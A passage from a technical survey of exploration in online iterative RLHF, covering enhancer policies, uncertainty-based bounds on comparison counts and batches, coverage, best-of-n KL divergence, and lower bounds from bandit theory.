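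Step 2 is ordinary RLHF with an unmodified reward, so developers can run it with existing tools such as PPO or DPO. Many bandit algorithms instead raise the estimated reward of uncertain responses, so that a single policy both explores and exploits. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) also leaves all exploration to an enhancer, because this makes the main policy easier to compute.

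The two policies can have different roles because only the main policy's loss counts. Developers release a main policy at the end, and only annotators see the enhancer's responses. A comparison requires one label whether the enhancer's response is good or poor, and a poor response can still show how much people value some feature.

### The limit on the enhancer in an example

Suppose again that λ = 1 and that the learner has 100 comparisons on politeness and none on accuracy. For some prompts the possible responses differ only in politeness, and for others only in accuracy. The starting model gives the polite response half the time and the accurate one 5% of the time. The learner estimates a reward of 0.29 for politeness and, because it has no data on accuracy, 0 for accuracy. At β = 0.1, the main policy then gives the polite response 95% of the time and the accurate one still 5% of the time.

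Suppose two candidates depart equally far from the main policy. One gives the polite response only 10% of the time. Its KL divergence from the main policy on the politeness prompts is 2.38, so its KL penalty is 0.24 at β = 0.1. Its average features differ from the main policy's by 0.85, but its uncertainty is only 0.085 because politeness is well measured. The other candidate gives the accurate response 90% of the time. Its penalty on the accuracy prompts is also 0.24, but its uncertainty is 0.85. With ρ = 1, the limit excludes the impolite candidate and admits the accurate one.

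If the learner drew both responses from the main policy, only 9.5% of the pairs on accuracy prompts would contain one accurate and one inaccurate response. Using the accurate candidate as the second policy would raise this to 86%.

Uncertainty does not depend on whether a change is an improvement. If the main policy gave accurate responses 95% of the time and the learner still had no data on accuracy, the enhancer would give mostly inaccurate ones. Comparing the two policies' responses would be just as informative as if the enhancer's were the more accurate ones.

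The example applies the limit to each kind of prompt separately. Xiong and colleagues average it over prompts, so a large gain on one prompt can offset an excessive departure on another. Their proof works for both versions.

### Why the optimal policy stays within the limit

Ideally, the learner would measure the feature differences between the main policy and π*, but π* is unknown. The limit in step 4 solves this problem because π* satisfies that limit with high probability.

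Fix a prompt x. Let J_x be the regularised objective at that prompt and Ĵ_x the same objective with the estimated reward. Since π* is optimal for the true reward,

0 ≤ J_x(π*) − J_x(π_t¹) = ⟨θ* − θ_t, φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π_t¹)⟩ + Ĵ_x(π*) − Ĵ_x(π_t¹).

The main policy is the Gibbs policy of the estimated reward, so the Gibbs identity gives Ĵ_x(π*) − Ĵ_x(π_t¹) = −β KL(π*‖π_t¹). Moving this term to the left and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality yields

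β KL(π*‖π_t¹) ≤ ⟨θ* − θ_t, φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π_t¹)⟩ ≤ ρ · ‖φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π_t¹)‖_(Σ_t⁻¹).

Averaged over prompts, this is the condition in step 4. It holds whenever the error of θ_t is within the confidence radius, and the log T term in ρ keeps the error within that radius in all T rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. So π* can be far from the main policy only where the estimated reward could be wrong by enough to account for the distance.

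The enhancer has the largest uncertainty of all candidates within the limit, and π* is one of them. Therefore

U_t(π*) ≤ U_t(π_t²).

The learner can compute only the right side. It also samples from π_t² in the next batch, so the data will cover the direction that determines the bound.

This inequality holds for any set of candidates that contains π*. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* first lets the enhancer be any policy and still proves that one of the main policies is good. It then adds a limit on the KL divergence so that the enhancer also converges to the optimal policy.

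### The guarantee for batches

Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues sets the batch size to m = d/(γ²ε²) and the number of batches T to order d, up to logarithms. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, there is then a round t_0 in which

J(π*) − J(π¹_(t_0)) ≤ ε − β · E[KL(π*‖π¹_(t_0))],

up to constants and logarithms. The total is mT, or about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to online iterative RLHF with open-source models, moves the KL term to the left side. In that form, the bound also implies that E[KL(π*‖π¹_(t_0))] is at most ε/β, so the policy is close to π* as a distribution and not only in value.

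The proof begins with the linear route from reward error to policy loss. In every round,

J(π*) − J(π_t¹) ≤ ρ · U_t(π*) − β · E[KL(π*‖π_t¹)],

and U_t(π_t²) can replace U_t(π*). What remains is to find a round in which the enhancer's uncertainty is bounded.

The potential lemma provides one. Let u_t² be the expected squared uncertainty of a pair in batch t, measured with a version of Σ_t that contains expected outer products in place of observed ones. By Jensen's inequality, u_t is at least as large as the uncertainty computed from average features. Batch t raises the log-determinant of this matrix by at least log(1 + u_t²), and T batches together cannot raise it by more than d log(1 + T/(λd)). So

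log(1 + u_1²) + … + log(1 + u_T²) ≤ d log(1 + T/(λd)).

At least one term is no larger than the average. If T ≥ d log(1 + T/(λd)), the average is at most 1, so in some round t_0 the squared uncertainty is at most e − 1, and u_(t_0) is at most √(e − 1) ≈ 1.31.

The actual Σ_t contains the responses that the learner sampled. Xiong and colleagues set λ to order d log(T/δ)/(mγ²B²), which is large enough for a standard concentration result to apply. Replacing the expected matrix with the actual one increases the uncertainty by a factor of at most √3, to about 2.3.

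The last step multiplies this uncertainty by the estimation error ρ. With the chosen λ, ρ is of order √(d log(T/δ)/(γ²m)). Substituting m = d/(γ²ε²) gives ε√(log(T/δ)), so the gap is of order ε up to a logarithmic factor. The uncertainty in the good round is only bounded, so the accuracy comes from the large batches, which make ρ small.

Two details of the published proof need correction, though neither changes the rate. Xiong and colleagues require T ≥ d log T, but the proof works only if T ≥ d log(1 + T/(λd)), and their λ shrinks like ε². For d = 10, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, with all unspecified constants set to 1, their condition gives 36 rounds for every ε. The full condition gives 42 rounds at ε = 0.1 and 95 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1, each batch would contain about 26,000 comparisons, or about 1.1 million in total.

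Xiong and colleagues choose the enhancer using the m prompts of the current batch, and they use a Chernoff bound to relate the uncertainty on these prompts to the uncertainty over the full prompt distribution. The printed bound omits a factor for the range of the uncertainties, which can be as large as 1/√λ. With the theorem's value of λ, restoring this factor adds less than 0.2 to the uncertainty. The bound also treats the enhancer as independent of the batch's prompts, although the learner has optimised the enhancer on those same prompts. Choosing the enhancer on a large separate pool of prompts avoids this problem and requires no extra labels.

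### Finding the good round

The theorem shows that a good round exists but does not identify it. Xiong and colleagues end their algorithm by using a validation set to pick the best main policy. The theorem's count does not include the validation labels. Estimating one policy's win rate against a fixed baseline to within a standard error of one percentage point takes up to 2,500 comparisons, so 42 policies take up to 105,000, about a tenth of the total in the example. Win rate also differs from the quantity in the theorem because it flattens out at large reward differences and omits the KL penalty.

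With linear rewards, the learner can choose which round's main policy to keep without a validation set. In every round, the gap is at most ρ · U_t(π_t²), up to the negative KL term, and the learner already computes U_t(π_t²) when it chooses the enhancer. It can therefore keep the main policy from the round with the smallest value, whose bound is at least as good as the bound for round t_0. The learner can compare rounds without knowing the unspecified constant in ρ, since ρ is the same in all of them. If it does know the constant, it can also stop as soon as ρ · U_t(π_t²) falls to the target.

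The potential lemma also limits the number of bad rounds, since u_t can exceed c in at most d log(1 + T/(λd))/log(1 + c²) of them. In the example with d = 10 and ε = 0.1, u_t is at most 2 in at least 16 of the 42 rounds, or in at least 69 if there are 100 rounds. Developers usually release the last policy, but the theorem gives no special guarantee for it. The bound for the last policy can be weak if the last enhancer finds a direction that earlier batches missed.

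### One comparison at a time

For m = 1, where ρ is of order √(d log(T/δ))/γ, Xiong and colleagues bound the main policy's regret. Summing the per-round bound and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Regret ≤ ρ · (U_1(π_1²) + … + U_T(π_T²)) ≤ ρ · √(6Td · log(1 + T/(dλ))),

where the last step uses the potential lemma and the factor of 3 for the actual matrix. The regret is therefore of order d√T/γ, up to logarithms. Dividing by T gives an average gap of about d/(γ√T), which falls below ε after d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons. This is the same total as for large batches.

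The enhancer's own regret has the same order. The decomposition used for π* gives

J(π_t¹) − J(π_t²) = E[⟨θ* − θ_t, φ(x,π_t¹) − φ(x,π_t²)⟩] + β · E[KL(π_t²‖π_t¹)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the inner product by ρ · U_t(π_t²), and the limit in step 4 bounds the KL term by the same amount. The enhancer is therefore worse than the main policy by at most 2ρ · U_t(π_t²), and worse than π* by at most 3ρ · U_t(π_t²). As the uncertainty falls, both policies approach π*.

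Without the limit, this argument fails because the KL term could be large. In the politeness and accuracy example with β = 1, an enhancer that always gave the accurate response would incur a KL penalty of about 3 on accuracy prompts, far more than any reward between 0 and 1 could offset. The enhancer's quality matters when users make the comparisons, because they have to read both responses.

### Uncertainty for neural reward models

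The formula for U_t needs fixed features. For other reward models, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* replaces it with an information ratio. This ratio divides a candidate function's disagreement with the fitted one on new pairs by a quantity that grows with their disagreement on past pairs, and takes the largest value over all candidates. A high ratio means some function fits the past almost as well as the current estimate but makes very different predictions for the new pairs. With linear rewards and Bradley–Terry choices, the ratio is at most 1 + e^B times the feature uncertainty. The proof then follows the same steps, with an eluder coefficient in place of d.

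For a neural network, computing this ratio would require searching over all settings of its weights. Both that paper and *RLHF Workflow* note that the uncertainty has no closed form in this case.

A learner can still estimate it with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where their predictions differ, the data leave the reward uncertain. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) attached 100 small networks to the last layer of a reward model and added an untrained random network to each, so that their predictions would differ where there were no data. For every prompt, the current policy generated 16 responses, and the algorithm selected the pair whose predicted choice probability varied most across the ensemble. One prompt asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative. The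 most uncertain pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least uncertain was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. A large reward model simulated the human choices. Exploration can explain at most part of the tenfold reduction in comparisons, because the method also updated the policy after every 64 comparisons, and online training without the ensemble did much better than offline training. All 16 responses come from the current policy, so the ensemble can only select among responses that this policy gives. In the accuracy example, 16 samples include at least one accurate response 56% of the time. That is far better than the 9.5% of random pairs that differ in accuracy, but well below what the enhancer achieves.

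Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) obtained a less favourable result in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 language models, used several rules to select one pair per prompt, and had another language model judge the pairs. They then trained the same starting model on each resulting dataset. The InfoMax rule, which selects the most uncertain pair, raised the average benchmark score after DPO by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Two rules that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. When the datasets were used to train a reward model, InfoMax raised the score by 0.297 and random selection by 0.278, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on this benchmark as insignificant.

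The theorem bounds the loss of the exact Gibbs policy of the estimated reward, not the loss of a model trained with DPO on the selected pairs, so these results do not contradict it. They show that the pairs most informative about the reward can be poor training examples for DPO, which changes the policy directly. The random pairs were also a strong baseline, since responses from 30 different models are already varied. The enhancer can help more when all responses come from one model with a narrow style.

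### Checkpoints, temperatures and best-of-n

Most developers do not estimate uncertainty. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), standard online sampling relies only on the policy's own randomness. Other developers obtain a second policy by modifying the main one. Xiong and colleagues interpret three such practices as approximate enhancers, because each makes the second policy differ from the main one while keeping the KL divergence moderate.

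Claude's developers compared responses from checkpoints saved at different points in training. Llama 2's developers varied the sampling temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the model's probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The third practice, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses from the main policy and keeps the one that a reward function scores highest.

The table applies these methods to the example with β = 0.1. The earlier checkpoint is the Gibbs policy of half the estimated reward, and the enhancer follows the limit on each prompt with ρ = 1. For accuracy prompts, the last column gives the share of pairs that contain one accurate and one inaccurate response.

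| Second policy | Polite | Accurate | Pairs that differ in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy again | 95% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Enhancer | 78% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| Earlier checkpoint | 81% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 81% | 19% | 22% |
| Best-of-8 by estimated reward | nearly 100% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Best-of-8 by true reward | nearly 100% | 34% | 35% |

None of the heuristics maximises uncertainty, so the inequality U_t(π*) ≤ U_t(π_t²) used in the proof is no longer guaranteed. The potential lemma applies to any sequence of pairs, so it still implies that the pairs in the data become less uncertain. But this no longer bounds the uncertainty of π*, whose features may differ from the main policy's in a direction that no batch covers.

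An earlier checkpoint differs from the main policy only along the estimated reward. In the example, that reward does not depend on accuracy, so training never changes how often the model is accurate, and no checkpoint helps. A higher temperature makes accurate responses more common, but it makes impolite ones more common to the same degree, even though the learner already has a good estimate of how politeness affects reward. A temperature below 1 reduces exploration, and at 0.7 the accurate response would appear only 1.5% of the time. Neither method compares the KL divergence with the uncertainty gained, so the bound on the enhancer's own regret no longer holds either.

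Best-of-n keeps the KL cost under control. Rank all responses by reward and let u be a response's position between 0 and 1. For one sample u is uniform, and for the best of n its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence between these two distributions is

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n,

which is about 1.2 at n = 8. At β = 0.1, moving to the best of eight responses therefore costs at most 0.12.

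This formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers state it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved the bound. With two equally likely responses, the divergence is 0.67 at n = 8 and never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is improbable. The paper also shows that the gap is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely response, so if no response is more likely than one in a million, the error at n = 8 is at most about 0.0001. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the upper bound to models with continuous outputs.

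The formula does not measure the information gained. Ranking by the estimated reward moves the second policy further toward responses that the learner already rates highly. In the example, this selects for politeness and leaves accuracy at 5%. Ranking by the true reward does better because it selects accurate responses when they appear. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* approximates this with a tournament among four responses, using the same preference model to judge the tournament and supply the training labels. With human judges, each tournament would require three extra comparisons, which the theorem does not count.

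*RLHF Workflow* pairs the best of eight responses with the worst of eight and says that this has the same guarantee as the enhancer. The guarantee would hold if the two policies jointly maximised uncertainty over a set containing both π_t¹ and π*, because their uncertainty would then be at least U_t(π*). But the implementation ranks responses by reward, which does not measure uncertainty. The same reward model also labels the pair, so the higher-ranked response always wins. The confidence radius assumes that labels are random with Bradley–Terry probabilities once the pair is fixed, so the bound on the estimation error does not apply either.

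## How many batches are needed

The exploration theorem of Xiong and colleagues sets the number of batches T to the smallest n with n ≥ d log n. Read literally, this gives T = 1, since log 1 = 0, but the proof requires the smallest n from which the inequality holds for every larger n as well. In the previous section's example, with d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, T is 36, with about 25,900 comparisons in each batch and 930,000 in total. The corrected condition raises T to 42 and the total to 1.09 million comparisons.

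At one batch a week, 42 batches would take almost ten months. Ten features is also very few; the last layer of a language model with seven billion parameters typically has 4,096. For that many, the same condition gives about 13,600 batches, or 260 years at one a week. Xiong and colleagues used three rounds in their experiments. Other analyses need far fewer batches, but they assume more about π_0 or about which responses the learner can produce.

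### Where the d comes from

The proof gives a bound for any number of batches. Up to constants and small sampling terms, the gap in the best round is at most

ρ · √(exp(Γ/T) − 1), where Γ = d log(1 + T/(λd)).

For T ≤ d, this bound is useless, however large the batches are. Bernoulli's inequality shows that exp(Γ/T) − 1 = (1 + T/(λd))^(d/T) − 1 is at least 1/λ when T ≤ d. The confidence radius ρ is at least of order √λ·B, so the bound is at least of order B, which is the largest possible reward difference.

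The bound fails because a batch may measure only one new direction. Suppose a prompt has one response whose features are all zero and ten others, each with a feature of its own. Uncertainty is a norm, and norms are convex, so the enhancer gains most by concentrating on one unfamiliar response instead of spreading its probability over all ten. The learner then needs about ten batches to measure every feature, even if each batch holds a million comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* likewise notes that with A possible responses, this type of algorithm needs on the order of A rounds.

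When the number of batches T is slightly above d, the bound can reach ε, but only with large batches. With T = kd, the batch size must grow like (1/ε)^(2k/(k−1)). This is 1/ε⁴ for k = 2 and 1/ε³ for k = 3, and the exponent approaches 2 as k grows.

Once T exceeds Γ, exp(Γ/T) − 1 is close to Γ/T. Since ρ² is of order d/(γ²m) up to a logarithm, the squared bound becomes about dΓ/(γ²mT). This depends on m and T only through their product, so the learner needs about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons in total, however it divides them into batches.

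Because λ shrinks like ε², the threshold Γ rises slowly as the target becomes stricter. At the total the theorem requires, Γ is about 2d log(B/ε). For d = 10, this gives 46 batches at ε = 0.1 and 92 at ε = 0.01, close to the exact values of 42 and 95.

The table shows the batch size that keeps the bound at the value it has for 42 batches of 25,900, with d = 10, B = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Batches T | Batch size m | Total comparisons |
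|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | no size is enough | – |
| 15 | 2.2 million | 34 million |
| 20 | 213,000 | 4.3 million |
| 30 | 52,000 | 1.6 million |
| 42 | 25,900 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 7,800 | 780,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 800,000 |

Increasing the number of batches from 42 to 1,000 changes the bound's total by less than a third, while reducing it from 42 to 15 multiplies the total by 31. A real learner with 15 batches may do much better than the bound.

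Good offline data does not reduce the required number of batches, T, in this analysis. The theorem for Option I, which fixes the second policy, has the same condition on T because its proof uses the same potential argument.

### Letting the data decide when to refit

The batches need not be equal. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, gave a rule for numeric rewards that keeps the policy fixed until the determinant of Σ has grown by a constant factor. Suppose the factor is 2. If a matrix Σ′ adds further outer products to Σ, then for every z

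‖z‖²_(Σ⁻¹) ≤ (det Σ′/det Σ) · ‖z‖²_(Σ′⁻¹).

A learner that still uses the old Σ therefore overstates any uncertainty by a factor of at most √2, and its regret bound grows by the same factor.

Over n comparisons, the determinant can double at most d log₂(1 + n/(λd)) times. For n = 1.09 million, d = 10 and the λ that Xiong and colleagues use when m = 1, this means at most 46 refits, which is close to the 42 that fixed batches needed.

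This argument uses only feature vectors, so it also works for feature differences between two responses, and the KL penalty does not affect it. The stretches between refits start short and get longer. If the data grow evenly in ten directions, each stretch eventually adds about 7% to the comparisons collected so far.

### Two batches when π_0 has good coverage

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* needs only two batches and no enhancer. Its algorithm has three steps:

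1. Draw m₁ prompts, sample both responses to each from π_0, and fit the reward to people's choices.
2. Compute the Gibbs policy of this first estimate, draw m₂ new prompts, and sample both responses from that policy.
3. Refit the reward to all m₁ + m₂ comparisons and output its Gibbs policy.

The batch sizes are of order

m₁ = (D²e^B/β²) · log(N/δ) and m₂ = (e^B/(βε)) · log(N/δ).

Here N is the covering number, the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function in the class. For linear rewards, log N is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. The final policy's gap is then of order ε with probability at least 1 − 6δ.

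The number D² measures the coverage of π_0. It bounds how large the squared error in a reward can be for any single response, relative to the average squared error on responses from π_0, after removing an error shared by all responses to the same prompt. For linear rewards, D² is at most the largest value of

‖φ(x,a) − φ(x,π_0)‖²_(V⁻¹),

where V is the covariance of the features under π_0, with the average for each prompt subtracted. If there is one feature, and π_0 gives a response with that feature with probability p, this value is (1 − p)/p whenever p is at most one half. A feature that appears in 5% of responses gives 19, and one that appears in 1 in 10,000 gives 9,999.

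The first batch has to reduce the reward error to β for every response, including rare ones, so its size depends on D² but not on ε. The second batch then comes from a policy with good coverage, so it can reach high accuracy without the extra comparisons that π_0's coverage would require. By the same argument, a learner that took all its data from π_0 would need about D²/(βε) comparisons, because rare responses would stay just as rare throughout the data.

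The next table compares the two approaches for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. It leaves out the factor e^B log(N/δ), which is the same for both.

| Probability of the feature under π_0 | D² | One batch from π_0 | Two batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 19 | 19,000 | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999,000 | 100,900 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 9,999,000 | 1,000,900 |

The number of samples can fall by at most a factor of β/ε, which is 10 here. When coverage is poor, the first batch contains nearly all the samples, and neither method is practical. Coverage can also be defined as the largest ratio π(a|x)/π_0(a|x) over all policies within a KL divergence of 2B/β from π_0. For this definition, the paper proves only a bound in which coverage multiplies 1/(βε), and it leaves open whether coverage could be an additive term instead.

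The paper also includes an experiment with the two batches on synthetic data, with five responses, ten-dimensional prompts and a uniform π_0. With equal batch sizes, the final policy had a much smaller gap than one learned from the same number of comparisons between responses sampled from π_0. A uniform policy over five responses has excellent coverage, so the experiment does not show what happens when a good response is rare under π_0.

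### Why more batches cannot improve the rate

The paper proves a matching lower bound in ε. For β < 1/4 and ε < 1/256, every algorithm needs at least of order

min(log N/(βε), log N/ε²)

comparisons on some problem. The bound also covers algorithms that refit after every comparison. Extra batches therefore cannot beat the 1/(βε) rate of the second batch. The lower bound contains neither D² nor e^B, so it leaves open whether the first batch must be as large as the theorem makes it.

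The paper's construction for numeric ratings shows where the two terms come from. It has M equally likely prompts with two responses each, one better than the other by a small amount c. Identifying the better response takes about 1/c² ratings per prompt, and ratings for one prompt don't help with another, so the total is about M/c². If c is small compared with β, giving the wrong response more weight lowers the objective by about c²/β, and setting this equal to ε gives M/(βε) ratings. If c is large compared with β, the reduction is about c, which gives M/ε².

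The d-batch and two-batch theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions about coverage. The d-batch theorem of Xiong and colleagues makes no coverage assumption, so the enhancer has to find the unmeasured directions. The two-batch algorithm assumes that π_0 already varies all directions, and it needs D²/β² comparisons if π_0 varies some of them only rarely.

Xiong and colleagues can avoid this because their policy-improvement oracle lets the enhancer produce a response that π_0 almost never gives. Training a real language model to give that response requires finding examples of it first, and the theorem does not include that work.

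### How on-policy batches improve coverage

Coverage can also improve over several rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple form of iterative DPO. Both responses come from the current policy, each update uses only the newest batch, and π_0 remains the reference policy.

They write a policy as proportional to π_0(a|x) · exp(⟨w, φ(x,a)⟩). In the notation used here, w = θ/β, and its norm is at most R = B/β. Their coverage measure, C(r), is the largest factor by which the feature variance of π* in any direction can exceed that of a policy whose parameter lies within a distance r of the optimal one. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r), though it may be much smaller.

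If the current parameter has error at most r, then after a batch of m comparisons the squared error is at most A · C(r)/m. The factor A contains the reward range, the dimension, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance under π*, and a logarithm. A smaller error gives the next policy better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The table gives an example with R = 5, C(r) = e^(2r) and m = 4,000A. The last column is for a learner that takes the same number of comparisons from π_0 alone.

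| Batches so far | Coverage factor C for the newest batch | Error bound, on-policy | Error bound, all data from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 109 | 0.17 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.019 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.016 | 1.17 |

After three batches, coverage is almost perfect, and the remaining error comes from noise in the labels. A learner that sampled only from π_0 would need about 5,300 times as many comparisons as the four on-policy batches to reach an error of 0.016.

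The theorem requires a batch size of at least order C(R), again leaving out the other factors. For any fixed s between 0 and 1, the squared parameter error after K rounds is then at most the larger of a noise term of order R²/m and R²s^(2K). A smaller s requires larger batches. To reach a parameter error of τ, the learner needs about log(R/τ) rounds and, for bounded rewards, about

max(R²/τ², C(R) · log(R/τ))

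comparisons in total. The suboptimality gap is at most βτ², so a gap of ε corresponds to τ² = ε/β. The first term becomes B²/(βε), the same dependence on β and ε as in the two-batch result.

Kim and colleagues also prove that offline learning from π_0 needs at least on the order of C(R)/τ² comparisons on some problems. Their construction has a single prompt, d responses with one feature each, a nearly uniform π*, and a very uneven π_0. They call the difference an exponential separation because coverage multiplies log(1/τ) in on-policy learning and 1/τ² in offline learning. When τ is small enough, the total number of comparisons still grows like 1/τ² in both cases, since no choice of responses removes the label noise, but on-policy learning removes the coverage factor from that term.

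The constants in the published formula are large. With d = 10, B = 1, s = 1/2 and an even feature covariance, it gives more than a million comparisons per batch, even with perfect coverage and before including the logarithmic factor. The result explains why a few on-policy rounds can help so much, but developers cannot use it to choose a batch size.

The batch size needed at each error level suggests how to divide the labels among rounds. Reducing an error of r by a fixed factor takes a batch of order C(r)/r². With C(r) = e^(2r), this quantity is 881 at r = 5, falls to 7.4 at r = 1, and rises to about 4,000 at r = 0.016. Kim and colleagues prove that, when coverage grows quickly enough with r, the learner can start with a large batch, shrink it over about log R rounds, and finish with one large batch, so the number of rounds doesn't depend on the target accuracy.

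This also explains why the two-batch algorithm can stop after its second batch. An error of 1 in w corresponds to an error of β in the reward. The two-batch algorithm's first batch is large enough to reach this level, whereas on-policy DPO can get there in several smaller steps. Once the error is this small, one more large batch is enough for either method.

### Planning the comparisons in advance

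Because uncertainty does not depend on labels, a learner can choose all its comparisons in advance. Kim and colleagues use this to obtain a second two-round algorithm, whose guarantee does not depend on the coverage of π_0. In each round, half the data come from the current policy and half from a fixed sampling distribution.

The fixed distribution is based on G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to minimise the largest prediction variance. For each prompt, the learner finds the distribution over responses that minimises the largest value of ‖φ(x,a) − φ(x,π)‖² in the inverse-covariance norm. This minimum is d, by a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz that Kim and colleagues adapt to centred features. A second design then chooses how often to use each prompt. Together, the two designs keep the squared uncertainty of every response to every prompt at most d².

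For bounded rewards, two rounds of about dR²/τ² comparisons are enough, where τ is now the error weighted by the feature covariance of π*. In terms of the suboptimality gap, this is about dB²/(βε). Kim and colleagues present their two-round method as an improvement on the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, which needs about d rounds and a new exploration policy in each.

For every prompt, the design requires a calculation over all possible responses, which is impossible for a language model unless the learner first restricts the responses to a short list. The method also removes the dependence on coverage only if it can produce the chosen responses, however unlikely they are under π_0.

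Zanette, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, showed that one batch can be enough for numeric rewards without a KL penalty when the learner has a sample of prompts. Their planner goes through the prompts one by one, selects the most uncertain response to each, and updates Σ as if it had observed the result. It changes its selection rule only when the determinant of Σ has doubled. The learner then collects real data with a random mixture of all the planner's rules, without adjusting the mixture in response to the rewards.

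When there are many possible responses, about d²/ε² unlabelled prompts and d²/ε² rewards are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. Without unlabelled prompts, the learner can do little better than choose responses at random, which may take exponentially many samples in d. Developers of language models usually have plenty of prompts. In experiments on simulated data and a Yahoo search-ranking dataset, Zanette and colleagues' method learned better policies from less data than standard exploration methods that ignored the unlabelled prompts.

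The planning step also works for comparisons if the planner selects the pair of responses with the most uncertain feature difference. By the error bound for logistic regression, one batch of about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons then estimates reward differences to within ε on an average prompt. The theorem of Xiong and colleagues uses the same total number of comparisons, but in about 2d log(B/ε) batches. The potential lemma also bounds the average squared error, so the quadratic route would reduce the number of comparisons to about d²/(βγ²ε) for small ε.

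Zanette and colleagues did not consider the main drawback of using a design for comparisons, which is that it favours pairs of responses with very different features. These responses may also have very different rewards, which makes the labels predictable and uninformative. A learner with several batches can avoid such pairs once it has a rough estimate of the reward, but a learner that plans a single batch in advance cannot.

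### Lower bounds on the number of batches

Most lower bounds in this area concern regret. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (Ruan, Yang and Zhou, 2020) gives a nearly complete account for linear contextual bandits with numeric rewards. The best possible regret over n steps grows like √n. To achieve this rate, a learner needs on the order of log log n batches if the contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If an adversary chooses the contexts, the learner needs about d log n policy changes, even when it can choose when to make them.

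Prompts in the RLHF model come from a fixed distribution, so the d log n lower bound does not apply. In this setting, Ruan and colleagues bound the regret of T batches by about √(d log K) · n^a, where K is the number of actions and a = 1/(2(1 − 2^(−T))). The exponent is 0.67 for two batches, 0.57 for three and 0.53 for four, so a few batches give most of the benefit. *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff* and later work refine these results. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) still describes log log n updates as the standard for independent contexts, compared with d log n for the determinant rule.

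*Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives a lower bound for learning from pairwise comparisons. With K options, T batches and n comparisons, regret is at least of order K · n^(1/T)/(T²g), where g is the smallest margin by which the best option wins. For a million comparisons, n^(1/T) is 1,000 with two batches and about 4 with ten. The bound does not transfer directly, because the options have no shared features and the objective has no KL penalty, but a KL-regularised learner probably faces a similar trade-off. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves regret of order log n with frequent refits, which corresponds to a suboptimality gap of about 1/k after k comparisons. If each batch makes the dataset q times as large, it adds regret of order q, and reaching n comparisons in T batches requires q = n^(1/T).

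Letting the learner choose batch sizes as it goes does not help much in related problems. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) proves that choosing sizes adaptively gives essentially the same worst-case regret as fixing them in advance when the reward is a smooth function of the action.

These bounds do not apply when only the final policy's quality matters, because poor responses during training then do not count against the learner. In the many-step problem that Liu studied, the learner can sample any action in any state. Taking equally many samples from each of K state–action pairs then gives the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, even among algorithms that choose each sample based on earlier ones. A better allocation improves only the constant, by a factor of at most K.

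A learner that can produce any response it plans to compare may therefore need only one batch. If the learner can sample only from π_0 and the policies it has trained, the offline lower bound of Kim and colleagues shows that one batch can require far more comparisons than several batches would. None of these results proves that ten batches produce a better final policy than two.

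## Drawing responses without an exploration bonus

The enhancer requires a search over policies, and it may select responses that a language model can hardly produce. A simpler scheme draws the second response from a fixed policy, usually π_0. Xiong and colleagues analysed this scheme combined with an offline dataset. Later papers proved that it also works without one, but their guarantees include a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

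### A fixed second policy with offline data

In Option I of Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, the main policy is still the Gibbs policy of the current reward estimate, and people compare its responses with those of π_0. The developers start with n_off offline comparisons and keep them in the data throughout.

On the linear route, the loss of the main policy π̂ depends on how the error in θ̂ lines up with the feature difference between π̂ and π*. Passing through π_0 splits this difference in two:

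φ(x,π̂) − φ(x,π*) = [φ(x,π̂) − φ(x,π_0)] − [φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π_0)].

Each batch compares π̂ with π_0, so it measures the first bracket directly. The second bracket contains the unknown π*, and the offline data have to cover it.

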